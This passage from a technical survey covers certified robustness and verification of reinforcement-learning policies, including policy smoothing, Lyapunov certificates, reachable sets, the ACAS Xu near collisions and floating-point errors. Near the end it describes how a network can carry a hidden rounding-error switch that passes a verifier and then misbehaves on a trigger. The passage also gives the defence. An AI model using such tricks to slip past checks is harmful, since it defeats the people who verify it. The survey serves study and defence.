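| 1/255 on each pixel, one round of Pong | 100 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 1/255 on each pixel, shortened Freeway | 250 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| 1/255 on each pixel, longer game | 1,000 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.075 on each of four cartpole inputs | 200 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 would obscure the picture. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, noise of 0.01 to 0.03 suited almost all the Pong policies. At 0.03, an agent that wins 99 per cent of 100-step rounds is guaranteed to win at least 50 per cent only up to a total budget of 0.07. Spread evenly over every pixel and frame, that is about one-fiftieth of a brightness level per pixel. Freeway policies tolerate noise of 1.0, and the same calculation over 250 steps gives a little under half a brightness level. Training with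 noise can raise the amount a policy tolerates, but for Pong the gap between 0.03 and 1.4 is very large.

The gap is small for cartpole. In experiments by Everett and colleagues, an attack of 0.075 on every input halved an ordinary agent's score. With noise of 0.8, the highest level Kumar and colleagues tested, an agent with a 99 per cent success rate would be guaranteed a success rate of at least 37 per cent under the same attack.

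These conversions are pessimistic because a Euclidean budget also allows attacks that the original limit forbids. With a size of 0.33, an adversary could change one pixel by 84 brightness levels instead of changing every pixel by one. With a total of 10.4, it could change every pixel of one frame by about 32 levels and leave the other 999 frames unchanged. A certificate for the larger set of attacks also covers the smaller one, but a policy that withstands small changes everywhere can still fail against one large change at the right moment.

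### Cartpole, Pong, Freeway and Mountain Car

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on the Atari games Pong and Freeway, cartpole, and Mountain Car. They shortened Pong to a single round, which the agent wins or loses, and ended Freeway after 250 steps. In Mountain Car, the agent succeeds if it reaches its destination within 999 steps. Its action, the car's acceleration, is continuous, and policy smoothing handles continuous actions without any change. For Atari and cartpole policies that read several recent frames, the adversary could alter each frame only once, when the agent first saw it.

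Kumar and colleagues also attacked ordinary policies with no added noise. The attack used its budget only at steps where it could make the agent take a much worse action, judged by the agent's own Q-values. In cartpole and one-round Pong, the ordinary agents' average returns under this attack fell below the smoothed agents' certified lower bounds. Apart from sampling error, this proves that the smoothed agents have the better worst case at those budgets. Comparing the results of two attacks could not prove this. Kumar and colleagues do not claim the same for Freeway or Mountain Car.

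The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Either the certificates are loose for these tasks or the attack was weak. The attack chooses its error by averaging the network's outputs over 128 noise samples, but the agent acts on a single, unpredictable sample. An error that works on average may therefore fail on the actual step.

The method failed on full games of Pong, which continue until one side scores 21 points. The certified bounds for the smoothed agent were lower than the ordinary agent's return under attack, so they no longer showed any benefit from smoothing. The formula can't be improved without further assumptions, because it is exact in at least one game. In that game, the agent makes one decision based on whether a noisy number is below a limit, and the whole reward depends on that decision. An adversary that uses its full budget to change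 the number lowers the success rate by exactly the amount in the formula.

In Pong, unlike that game, only the ball's momentum and the paddles' positions carry over after each point, so a mistake in one round barely affects the next. If spoiling one round takes a budget of $b$, spoiling 25 rounds takes $5b$. The certificate still covers the case where a single error ruins every later round. To cover the larger budget, the developer would have to add five times as much noise, which the agent cannot tolerate. A better bound would have to use the fact that the rounds are nearly independent, which requires some knowledge of the environment.

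### Can the same episodes give a higher bound?

In *ReCePS*, Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2023) argue that splitting the return into thresholds discards information, and their method bounds the average return directly. An attack changes how likely each episode is, and its budget limits how far these probabilities can move. ReCePS looks for the lowest average return over all sets of probabilities within that limit. A result from convex optimisation reduces this search over infinitely many sets to a search over two numbers.

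ReCePS uses 1,000 episodes to choose the two numbers and 10,000 new ones to compute a bound that holds with 99 per cent confidence. It needs new episodes because the two numbers were fitted to the first set, so a bound computed from that set would be too optimistic. A poor choice of numbers lowers the bound but does not make it invalid.

Mu and colleagues report higher certified returns than policy smoothing on cartpole and especially Freeway, with an advantage that grows with the budget and shrinks as the noise increases. This is surprising, because the threshold method is already exact for the average return. In a one-decision game like the earlier one, but with many possible rewards that fall steadily as the noisy number rises, an adversary who raises the number by $B$ simultaneously lowers the chance of passing every threshold by the full amount in the formula. Someone who knew only the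 exact distribution of returns without an attack could therefore not prove a higher average. Either the improvement comes from better handling of sampling error, or one of the two calculations contains a mistake.

ReCePS also certifies returns when the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all entries, again with Gaussian noise. Policy smoothing already covers this case, because the Euclidean size of a perturbation never exceeds that sum. The two are equal when only one entry changes, which is the worst case in the proof, so a separate analysis cannot give a better formula. The formula printed in *ReCePS* for the distance between the noisy distributions with and without an attack gives about 0.32 instead of 0 when there is no attack. This may be only a misprint, but it is a reason to check the published bounds against the code.

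Its extension to attacks on actions adds more. The adversary may replace a limited number of the agent's actions during an episode, and the agent defends itself by sometimes choosing a bad action on purpose. A few more bad actions then change the distribution of episodes less than they would if the agent always took its best action. In cartpole, Mu and colleagues found that more randomness made the policy more robust. But the agent also makes these deliberate mistakes when nobody is attacking it.

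### Better noisy policies and worse outcomes

No certificate can exceed the return that the noisy policy earns without an attack, so a policy that copes better with noise can have a higher guarantee. In 2024, Sun, Gao and Weng criticised earlier smoothed agents for earning low returns even without an attack, and proposed new ways to train them. CAMP is a 2025 training method whose developers report up to twice the certified return of the methods they compared it with. Doubling a very low bound may still leave it low, and neither approach removes the limit set by the ratio of the budget to the noise.

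A guaranteed average can also hide poor results in the worst episodes. Suppose a noisy policy earns 1 in 99 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest. Without an attack, the worst tenth of its episodes average 0.9. Under an attack with $B = \sigma$, the certified overall average is still 0.91, but the guaranteed average for the worst tenth is only 0.08, because failures may make up more than nine-tenths of those episodes. Policy smoothing bounds the probability that the return passes each threshold, so the same sampled episodes can provide both figures. Li, Panda and Xiang's 2026 paper on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning certifies objectives that give bad outcomes extra weight. Such certificates are more relevant to safety, but they depend on rare failures, which are the hardest part of the distribution to estimate from samples.

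## Proofs about the policy and its environment together

Policy smoothing uses no knowledge of the environment. Control engineers often have such knowledge, for example the equations of motion for a pendulum, a vehicle or a drone. They can use it to prove that the closed loop stays safe from every starting state in a region, and in some cases they can train a policy and its proof together.

### How over-estimates compound

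Consider a vehicle that should follow a line. Let $x$ be its distance from the line in metres, with negative values on the left. Without steering, the distance grows by 20 per cent at each step. The policy steers back by 0.7 times the distance, but never by more than 0.7 metres:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = -\max\bigl(-0.7,\ \min(0.7,\ 0.7\,x_t)\bigr)$$

Within 1 metre of the line, the distance halves at every step, because 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. A vehicle that starts anywhere in that range is within a millimetre of the line after ten steps.

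A verifier has to establish this by computing the reachable set for each step. The simplest way is to bound the network's output over the current set and then put those bounds into the equation of motion. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, the steering lies between −0.7 and 0.7, so the computed limit after one step is 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9 metres, although the true limit is 0.5 metres. The calculation allows for a vehicle that is 1 metre to the right and steers further right, which the policy never does. The next step starts from this oversized set and enlarges it again. After ten steps the computed limit is 24 metres, while the true limit is a millimetre.

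A better method keeps the link between the state and the action. Suppose the linear bounds from a convex relaxation show that the steering is within 0.05 of $-0.7x$. Then the next position is within 0.05 of $0.5x$, so the limit on the position shrinks from 1 metre to 0.55 metres after one step and eventually settles at 0.1 metres. The bounds on the network are still loose, but the steering now cancels most of the uncertainty in position instead of adding to it.

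The same calculation can account for sensor error, because Everett includes bounded measurement noise in the formula for the next reachable set. For the vehicle, a sensor that is off by up to 0.1 metres can change the steering by up to 0.07 metres. With exact bounds on the network, the limit then settles at 0.14 metres, whatever error an adversary picks at each step.

Everett measured the effect of these choices on a double integrator, an object with a position and a velocity that the policy accelerates or brakes. The policy was a network with two layers of five units. The error in the next table is the area of the computed rectangle divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around simulated states, minus 1. The last column shows how many times as wide the computed rectangle is as the smallest one, averaged over the two dimensions.

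| Method | Time | Error | Times too wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and dynamics separately, linear bounds | 0.02 s | 654,556 | 809 |
| Network and dynamics separately, intervals with splitting | 0.89 s | 70,218 | 265 |
| Jointly, linear programming | 0.02 s | 1,590 | 40 |
| Jointly, linear programming, start set in 16 pieces | 0.26 s | 34 | 6 |
| Jointly, semidefinite programming | 43 s | 207 | 14 |
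| Jointly, semidefinite programming, start set in 16 pieces | 670 s | 12 | 4 |

Treating the network and the dynamics jointly reduced the error about 400-fold and took no extra time. Semidefinite programming, a slower kind of convex optimisation, gives a tighter relaxation. Yet the fast method on 16 small pieces was about 160 times faster than the slow method on the whole set, and its error was six times smaller. (The tutorial's text credits the split version with a 4,000-fold speed-up, which its own table contradicts.)

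Splitting helps so much because a relaxation becomes looser as its input set grows. A wide reachable set at one step leads to loose bounds on the network, which make the next set wider. Starting with small pieces limits this growth from the first step. As with a single network, though, the number of pieces grows exponentially with dimension. Using four pieces per dimension produces 16 for the double integrator but nearly 17 million for a system with twelve state variables.

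### A proof without a time limit

A sequence of reachable sets covers only the computed steps, unless a later set fits inside an earlier one. With a sensor error of 0.1 metres, the vehicle's start set from −1 to 1 leads to a set from −0.57 to 0.57. This lies inside the start set, so the same argument applies at every later step, and the vehicle always stays within 1 metre of the line.

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, aim for policies whose safety a verifier can prove over a fixed number of steps. That suits a task with a definite end, such as a landing, but in a task that continues, the agent may fail on the first step the proof doesn't cover.

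Lyapunov functions remove the time limit in a different way. A Lyapunov function $V$ assigns each state a number that behaves like energy. It is zero at the point where the system should come to rest and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers it by at least a fixed fraction, the system must approach the resting point. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, require this of every state $x_t$ in a box $\mathcal{B}$:

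$$V(x_t) < \rho \;\Rightarrow\; V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t) \ \text{ and } \ x_{t+1} \in \mathcal{B}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a small positive constant that sets how fast $V$ must fall. The states in the box with $V$ below the threshold $\rho$ form the region of attraction, from which the system is certain to converge. The condition involves only one step from each state, so a verifier that proves it everywhere never has to pass an over-estimated set on to the next step, and the over-estimation does not compound.

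For the vehicle, the check is short enough to do by hand. Take $V(x) = |x|$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, and suppose the policy sees its true position. Within 1 metre of the line, $V$ halves at each step, which is more than enough. Farther out, the steering is at its limit and the next distance is $1.2|x| - 0.7$. The condition requires

$$1.2\,|x| - 0.7 \;\le\; 0.99\,|x| \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad |x| \le \frac{0.7}{0.21} \approx 3.33$$

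The vehicle therefore returns to the line from anywhere within 3.33 metres. Beyond 3.5 metres, the drift is stronger than the steering. A vehicle 4 metres away is 4.1 metres away one step later, and no policy with the same steering limit could bring it back.

### Training the policy and its certificate together

Nobody can guess a good Lyapunov function for a drone, so researchers train one. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) represents it as a neural network. A solver searches for states that violate the Lyapunov condition, training corrects the network at those states, and the cycle repeats. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) replaces the solver with a faster gradient search and uses α,β-CROWN for the final proof.

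That final proof can be slow, taking 8.9 hours for a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane. Shi and colleagues attribute the delay to the training, which removes violations at individual states but does not tighten the bounds that a verifier computes.

Everett suggested in 2021 that building verification into training might produce controllers that are safe by construction. Shi and colleagues do this for Lyapunov stability. They combine the policy, the Lyapunov network and the equations of motion into one function $g$ that is positive only where the condition fails. They then compute an upper bound on $g$ over a box of states and train both networks to push that bound down to zero. The proof must cover every state in $\mathcal{B}$, whereas ordinary certified training covers only a small ball around each example. A single bound over all of $\mathcal{B}$ would be extremely loose.

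Their method therefore cuts $\mathcal{B}$ into smaller boxes. After each training pass through the boxes, it halves every box on which it cannot yet prove the condition, along whichever dimension lowers the training loss most. A separate term in the loss uses a gradient attack to remove obvious violations early. Another rewards a large region of attraction, because the networks could otherwise satisfy the condition by making $V$ exceed $\rho$ almost everywhere, which would leave a region too small to be useful. When training ends, α,β-CROWN attempts the complete proof, starting from the boxes that training produced.

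The vehicle example shows why the boxes should differ in size. Suppose a verifier uses plain intervals to prove that $V$ falls everywhere between $a$ and $b$ metres from the line, with $a$ at least 1. The next distance is at most $1.2b - 0.7$ and the current one is at least $a$, so the proof succeeds only if $1.2b - 0.7 < a$. A box that starts at 1 metre can be about 0.42 metres wide, but one that ends at 3 metres must be narrower than 0.1 metres. The margin is thinnest near the edge of the region of attraction, so the verifier has to make most of its cuts there. A uniform grid would have to use the smallest box size everywhere.

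The next table compares the 2024 method with that of Shi and colleagues, who report both sets of results. In the output-feedback versions, the policy receives measurements instead of the full state. The growth columns compare the two regions of attraction, and the last column shows how much of the box $\mathcal{B}$ the newer region fills.

| System | State variables | Proof time, 2024 method | Proof time, Shi and colleagues | Growth in volume | Average growth per dimension | Share of box |
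|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 25 s | 2.2 s | 2.4× | 1.6× | 79% |
| Pendulum, output feedback | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 2.0× | 1.2× | 52% |
| Planar drone | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 17× | 1.6× | 1.0% |
| Planar drone, output feedback | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 164× | 1.9× | 0.1% |

Comparing volumes exaggerates both the progress and the shortfall when there are many dimensions. In eight dimensions, a region with 164 times the volume extends only about 1.9 times as far in each, and a region that fills 0.1 per cent of the box still spans roughly 40 per cent of the box's width in each. Even so, the newer method proved a larger region in less time on every system in the table.

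Verification takes steeply more work as dimension grows. α,β-CROWN examined about 14,000 boxes for the pendulum with the weak motor, 154 million for the drone and 2.7 billion for the drone with output feedback. The last proof took 0.8 hours when the verifier loaded the boxes from training, but had not finished after 12 hours when it started from scratch. Training took two hours. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they, like earlier researchers, handled only systems with few dimensions, and that verification may fail altogether on larger ones.

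Such a proof also depends on correct code for the equations of motion and the condition itself. A 2023 method had produced controllers for another small aircraft, a planar vertical take-off model, but the 2024 researchers found a fault in the implementation, and the 2023 training no longer worked once they fixed it. Shi and colleagues did obtain a proof for this system, in 16 seconds.

### Sensor errors that never stop

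The state-feedback proofs assume that the policy receives the true state, so they don't cover false observations. Output-feedback proofs come closer to covering them. An estimator reconstructs the state from the measurements, and the certificate treats the estimator's error as part of the state, so the pendulum's two state variables become four. The guarantee then covers a controller that starts with a wrong estimate of the state.

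The condition that Shi and colleagues prove does not cover an adversary who falsifies every reading. In that condition, the next state depends only on the current state and the estimator's current error, so no new error enters later, and convergence means that the estimate becomes correct. An adversary who keeps tampering with the sensor can prevent that.

For the vehicle, a sensor error of up to 0.1 metres means that the next distance can be as large as $0.5|x| + 0.07$ metres. This is smaller than $|x|$ only if the vehicle is more than 0.14 metres from the line. Closer in, the adversary can push the vehicle away, so it need not converge to the line and no Lyapunov function can prove that it does. A verifier could prove the weaker claim that the vehicle approaches a band extending 0.14 metres on either side of the line and never leaves the band after entering it. The sensor error doesn't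 move the outer edge of the region of attraction, since a vehicle 3 metres away steers as hard as it can whether its sensor reads 2.9 or 3.1.

A bounded region around the target is usually good enough in practice, but proving it takes more work because the verifier must check every allowed observation at every state. If each of a drone's six readings can be wrong independently, the verifier has twelve inputs to split instead of six. Given how fast the number of boxes grew between six and eight dimensions, this could easily make the proof infeasible.

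### When the dynamics are random

Wind and slippery roads make the next state uncertain even when the action is fixed. If the randomness is bounded, a verifier can assume the worst case within those bounds. But some random events are rare and severe, and a proof that assumes they happen at every step will fail for almost any policy.

Suppose the vehicle is within 1 metre of the line and its tyres slip on one step in ten. A slip doubles the distance instead of halving it. No Lyapunov function can fall at every step, but it can fall on average. For $V(x) = |x|$, the average next value is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.65$ times the current one. A quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value is called a supermartingale. If it is also never negative, a classical result, Ville's inequality, limits how likely it is ever to become large:

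$$\Pr\bigl[\,V(x_t) \ge \lambda \ \text{ at some time } t\,\bigr] \;\le\; \frac{V(x_0)}{\lambda}$$

Suppose the vehicle starts 0.1 metres from the line and is unsafe if it ever gets 1 metre away. With $V = |x|$, the chance that it becomes unsafe is at most 10 per cent over an unlimited number of steps. Other choices of $V$ give very different bounds for the same policy and road.

| Certificate $V$ | Average change per step | Proved limit on the risk |
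|---|---|---|
| $\lvert x\rvert$ | × 0.65 | 10% |
| $x^2$ | × 0.63 | 1% |
| $\lvert x\rvert^3$ | × 0.91 | 0.1% |
| $x^4$ | × 1.66 | none, since $V$ rises on average |

The choice of $V$ can change the proved risk a hundredfold, so it makes sense to search for a good one. Chatterjee, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2023), in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, train a neural certificate along with the policy. A learner proposes both, and a verifier checks whether the certificate is valid.

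Unlike the guarantee from policy smoothing, this kind holds for each starting state separately and does not depend on a sample of episodes. But it requires the exact probabilities of the random events. If the tyres slip on one step in five, $|x|^3$ rises by 70 per cent per step on average, and the proof of a 0.1 per cent risk no longer holds. The best power of $|x|$ is then $x^2$, which proves that the risk is at most 1 per cent. To cover false observations as well, $V$ would have to fall on average under the worst allowed observation at every state.

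### Bounding the return through a learned model

Reinforcement learning is most useful where nobody has written down the equations of motion. In such settings, Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023) learn a model of the environment from recorded experience and prove a lower bound on the return inside that model, as described in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*. Their method, CAROL, is unrelated to CARRL, the run-time defence.

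CAROL starts from a single state. At each step, it widens the current box of possible states to include every allowed false observation, then uses bounds on the policy to find the possible actions. From those actions and the unwidened box of true states, it computes the possible rewards and next states. Adding the lower ends of the reward ranges gives a lower bound on the return. For random environments, CAROL fixes the random draws, computes the bound, and averages the result over many draws and starting states.

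A two-step example from the paper shows the arithmetic. The state starts at 1. The policy's action equals its observation, which an adversary can shift by up to 0.5. The reward is the state plus the action, and the next state is that same sum plus noise that averages zero.

| | Without an attack | All allowed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First observation and action | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| First reward | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
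| Second state, on average | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Second observation and action | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Second reward | 4 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| Total | 6 | 4 to 8 |

The floor of 4 is exact here because an adversary who always shows a value 0.5 too low achieves it. In longer episodes with real networks, the boxes include combinations that cannot happen, as they did for the double integrator.

During training, CAROL compares the ordinary return in the model with the certified floor and penalises the policy if the difference is too large. In the experiments, this comparison covered only one step at a time, though the certificates computed after training covered more steps. Each training step took about twice as long as in model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), the method CAROL builds on.

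### How model error enters the guarantee

A proof inside a learned model applies to the real environment only if the model is accurate enough. CAROL allows for model error in two places. The first is in the calculation, where it widens the box of next states by the model's error limit $\varepsilon_E$ at every step. If the model in the example can be wrong by 0.1 about the next state, the second state may be as low as 1.4, the second reward as low as 2.3, and the floor falls from 4 to 3.8. Earlier errors roughly double at each step because the state does in this environment. After ten steps, an error of 0.1 per step could add up to about 102.

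The other allowance is a deduction for the chance that the model is wrong by more than $\varepsilon_E$. Let $\delta_E$ be that chance at a single step, $T$ the number of steps, $N$ the number of sampled runs and $\hat R$ the average floor. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the return $R$ under the worst adversary satisfies

$$R \;\ge\; \hat R \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{\delta N}} \;-\; \bigl(1-(1-\delta_E)^T\bigr)\,C$$

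where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the floor between runs. The constant $C$ depends on the largest error the model could ever make and on how strongly the model and the policy react to changes in their inputs. If the two together amplify small differences, $C$ grows exponentially with $T$.

In the experiments, $\varepsilon_E$ was the error that the model stayed within 90 per cent of the time, so $\delta_E$ was 0.1. The factor in front of $C$ is then 0.65 after ten steps and 0.88 after twenty. Keeping the factor at 0.01 over a full episode of 1,000 steps would require a model that exceeds its error limit only once in 100,000 steps. With 25 starting states and 95 per cent confidence, the sampling term subtracts about 0.9 standard deviations of the floor.

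Yang and colleagues plot their certified results as values of $\hat R$ per step. These values include the wider boxes but not the two deductions, so they are higher than what the theorem guarantees. An earlier version of the work, *Policy Optimization with Robustness Certificates* (January 2023), set $\varepsilon_E$ to zero in every certified result. The later version measured this error, which was a clear improvement and lowered the certified values without changing their general pattern.

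The theorem needs the error limit to hold for every state and action, but the researchers estimated it from a held-out fifth of their recorded transitions. An adversary may steer the robot into states that those recordings hardly cover, where the model is likely to be least accurate.

Even with these allowances, the certificates covered only short horizons. Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated robots and certified perturbations of 1/255, or about 0.004, although they had trained the policies for perturbations 13 to 19 times as large. The certified return was poor by step 10 for Ant and step 20 for HalfCheetah. Within these limits, CAROL's policies had higher certified returns than policies from SA-PPO, Radial and MBPO, which is good evidence that training on the model's bounds makes a policy easier to certify.

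The attack experiments are less informative because Yang and colleagues used only the maximal action difference attack. Under this attack, CAROL did about as well as SA-PPO on Hopper and Ant, better on HalfCheetah and worse on Walker2d. Their SA-PPO policy for Hopper kept a return of 3,214, more than twice what similar policies kept under stronger attacks.

### Safety for a policy that sees images

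Lyapunov functions and reachable sets describe physical quantities such as distance and speed. A policy that drives from camera images receives thousands of pixels instead, and no one can write down which combinations of pixels represent a collision. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) therefore divides the policy into two networks. One estimates the positions of nearby vehicles from the image, and the other chooses an action from those positions. The paper defines safety in terms of the true positions, which a simulator supplies.

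To certify a single decision, a verifier bounds the estimated positions over every allowed change to the image. It then bounds the Q-values over that range of positions, which gives a list of actions the adversary might be able to trigger. The method then works like CROP's tree search, with the simulator producing the next image after each action. If no path through the tree reaches an unsafe state, the policy is safe for that size of perturbation.

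This works even if the position estimates are inaccurate. A policy that misplaces a lorry by 5 metres still passes if every action it might take as a result is safe in the simulator. This is an advantage over CARRL, which relies on the network's own value estimates.

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik track safety instead of return. They argue that attacks are rare, and that what matters during an attack is whether the car crashes, not how efficiently it drives. A single reward combines safety and efficiency, so it doesn't measure safety on its own.

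They tested it in a driving simulator on a three-lane motorway, a two-way road and a motorway exit. A state counted as unsafe if the car collided or came within one unit of distance of another vehicle. The proofs covered 5, 10 or 15 steps. At 15 steps, the search explored less than 0.001 per cent of the full tree of possible action sequences.

Policies trained without adversarial training, or with ordinary adversarial training, received no meaningful certificates. A hybrid method gave the most consistent results. It trains the whole policy on Radial's loss, then trains the position estimator again on the bounds computed for it. The hybrid achieved high ordinary reward and good certified safety in all three scenarios, though other methods did better in some of them.

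The proof needs a single known starting state and a deterministic simulator that can produce the image the camera would see in each future state. It also assumes that the policy has access to its own car's position. The researchers point out that needing a simulator is a weaker requirement than needing explicit equations of motion, as most verification methods do. But if another driver brakes when the simulator predicted a constant speed, the car enters a state outside the tree and the certificate no longer applies.

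### What each proof covers

The methods differ so much in their assumptions that the number of state variables alone is a poor measure of progress. The next table shows the largest or most demanding case in each set of experiments, except for reachable sets, where it shows the double integrator.

| Method | System | Needs | Duration of the proof | New false observation at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
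| Reachable sets (Everett) | 2 state variables, 10 hidden units | Equations of motion | As many steps as computed | Yes, within known limits |
| Lyapunov, state feedback (Shi and colleagues) | 6 state variables | Equations of motion | Unlimited | No |
| Lyapunov, output feedback (Shi and colleagues) | 8 variables, including estimator errors | Equations of motion | Unlimited | No, only a wrong initial estimate |
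| Position estimates and tree search (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik) | Driving from images | Deterministic simulator and one known start | 15 steps | Yes |
| CAROL (Yang and colleagues) | Walking robots, 11 or more state variables | Recorded experience | Fewer than about 20 steps | Yes |

Engineers can produce a neural policy together with a proof, but the strongest proofs are for small systems with known equations and accurate sensors. The safety-certificate benchmark in the 2026 verifier competition used similarly small systems.

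The two methods that handle larger observations and an adversary at every step both start from individual states and cover only a few steps. Extending them to a region of starting states would require the same splitting that limits the Lyapunov proofs. A region that gives each of Hopper's 11 state variables a range of values has 2,048 corners, and a proof must also cover every state between them.

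## Tests of what certificates leave out

In the 2026 verification contest, three verifiers decided every question about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, but none of those questions was about whether two aircraft collide. A typical question was whether the networks always advise a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. That covers a single decision, whereas a collision also depends on how the aircraft responds and on the advice it receives a second later.

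### Unsafe encounters between verified decisions

Engineers fitted these networks to a precomputed table of advice rather than training them by trial and error. To compute the table, they modelled encounters as a Markov decision process and solved it by dynamic programming, which finds the best action in each state from the values of the states that can follow.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft together under favourable conditions. They assumed that sensors are perfect, that the aircraft turns exactly as advised and without delay, and that the other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight at constant speed. Every encounter starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, just outside the range in which the networks operate. An encounter counts as unsafe if the aircraft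 come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

Bak and Tran divided the unsafe states into about 1.3 million pieces and traced each one backward, one second at a time. They kept only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the unsafe state. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which kept the number of cases finite and let them check the networks by running them on each grid point. If a path reached back to a valid starting state, it was a near collision in the rounded system, and they replayed it without rounding.

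Within a minute, Bak and Tran found encounters in which the original networks also failed. In one, a slow aircraft starts turning as soon as the intruder comes into range and is still hit. In another, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks' advice turns it back. In a third, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision, as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. This is a tiny physical change but the largest possible jump in the network's input, and they consider the jump a likely cause.

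Many of the failures involve a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, but the aircraft's low speed may not fully explain them. An intruder at the top speed of 1,200 feet per second takes about 50 seconds to cross the networks' range. Even the slowest aircraft covers about 5,000 feet in that time, ten times the required separation, though it loses some of that distance to turning.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes when they considered only aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That proof does not cover the original networks, which receive unrounded inputs. They again found a failure in the original system at speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

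Random simulation would have missed much of this. Each batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude contained an average of 17 unsafe ones. Across 100 such batches, the fastest aircraft in an unsafe encounter flew at 452 feet per second, while tracing backwards found an unsafe encounter at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft were also climbing or descending relative to each other, only about one batch in 14 contained an unsafe encounter.

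The unsafe encounters are consistent with the earlier proofs, because networks can satisfy every verified property and still steer an aircraft into danger. They also don't show that a collision-avoidance system in service is unsafe. The networks compress the table of an early prototype, and we can't tell from the encounters alone whether the fault lies in the compression, the table or the limited range. Engineers usually judge such systems by how much they reduce the total number of near collisions. A system can do well on that measure and still cause a few that would not otherwise have happened, such as the one in which the aircraft turns back.

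### Proofs about numbers the computer does not use

Most verifiers treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers. Computers actually use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after every operation. In the common double-precision format, adding 2,020 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 2,020 is lost in rounding. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 2,020 gives the correct answer, 2,020. The order of operations can therefore change which action a program takes, and a proof over real numbers doesn't account for this.

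Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this gap to refute certificates for honestly trained image networks. They dimmed each test image until MIPVerify, a verifier that is exact in theory, could only just certify it. They then took the allowed perturbation that came closest to changing the label and altered its pixels by up to 0.0000002, on a scale from 0 to 1, until rounding errors changed the label. They tried this on 64 images with each of five standard programs for running the same network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image inside the certified set that the program labeled differently.

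Jia and Rinard searched for images at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so the failure rate is a poor guide to typical observations. A policy with a comfortable margin between its best two actions is unlikely to change its choice because of errors this small. CROWN's looser bounds happened to protect it here, and it certified none of the dimmed images. But it failed when Jia and Rinard could design the network as well as choose the image.

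A dishonest supplier could make rounding errors much more harmful. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) added a hidden switch to a network that recognises handwritten digits. One unit adds a huge number, subtracts it again and adds 1. The deployed program adds the 1 last and gets 1, but the solver inside MIPVerify loses the 1 to rounding and gets 0. The verifier therefore treats the switch as permanently off. In the deployed program, slightly brightening the top-left pixel turns the switch on, and the network then reports the next digit up.

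MIPVerify found that perturbations could cause errors on 4.38 per cent of test images, the same figure as for the network without the switch, but the true figure was 100 per cent. A policy with a similar switch could pass verification and then take a dangerous action whenever an attacker showed it the right pattern.

Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence against this attack. They changed every weight at random by up to one part in a billion, which left the accuracy unchanged and permanently disabled the switch about half the time. In one case where the switch still worked, MIPVerify exposed it on 98.3 per cent of test images. An inspector could therefore certify the altered network and require the supplier to deploy that version.

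Some verifiers avoid the solver's mistake by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the exact real-number result lies between them. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because the deployed program may compute a different result. In the example above, such a verifier would correctly bound the result near 2,020, but a program that adds in the wrong order would output 0. The order and precision of operations can vary between processors, and an attacker can design a network that uses those differences to behave differently once deployed. Szász and colleagues report that this attack works against every sound verifier they know of.

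Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger perturbation set than necessary gives no guarantee against rounding errors, because a network can be built to magnify them. A proof would have to bound the error from every rounding step in the exact program that will run, and changing the hardware or software could invalidate it. They suggest restricting weights and intermediate results to a coarse grid, so that rounding each result to the nearest grid point removes the errors.

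Bak and Tran's method avoids the problem differently. If a policy rounds its few inputs to a grid, engineers can run the program on every possible input. The results apply to the aircraft only if it runs the same program. Testing every input works for a policy with five inputs but not for one that takes a camera image.

### Small changes that fall outside the ball

A certificate that covers changes of one brightness level in each pixel of an Atari screen does not cover shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel. The shift looks just as harmless to a person, but it may turn a pixel at the edge of a bright object from black to white.

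Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested changes of this kind, which require no knowledge of the network and are the same for every frame. The table gives average scores in two games, where good agents score over 1,000 and 21 respectively. The first row shows an attack that uses the network to find a small change that alters the agent's action.

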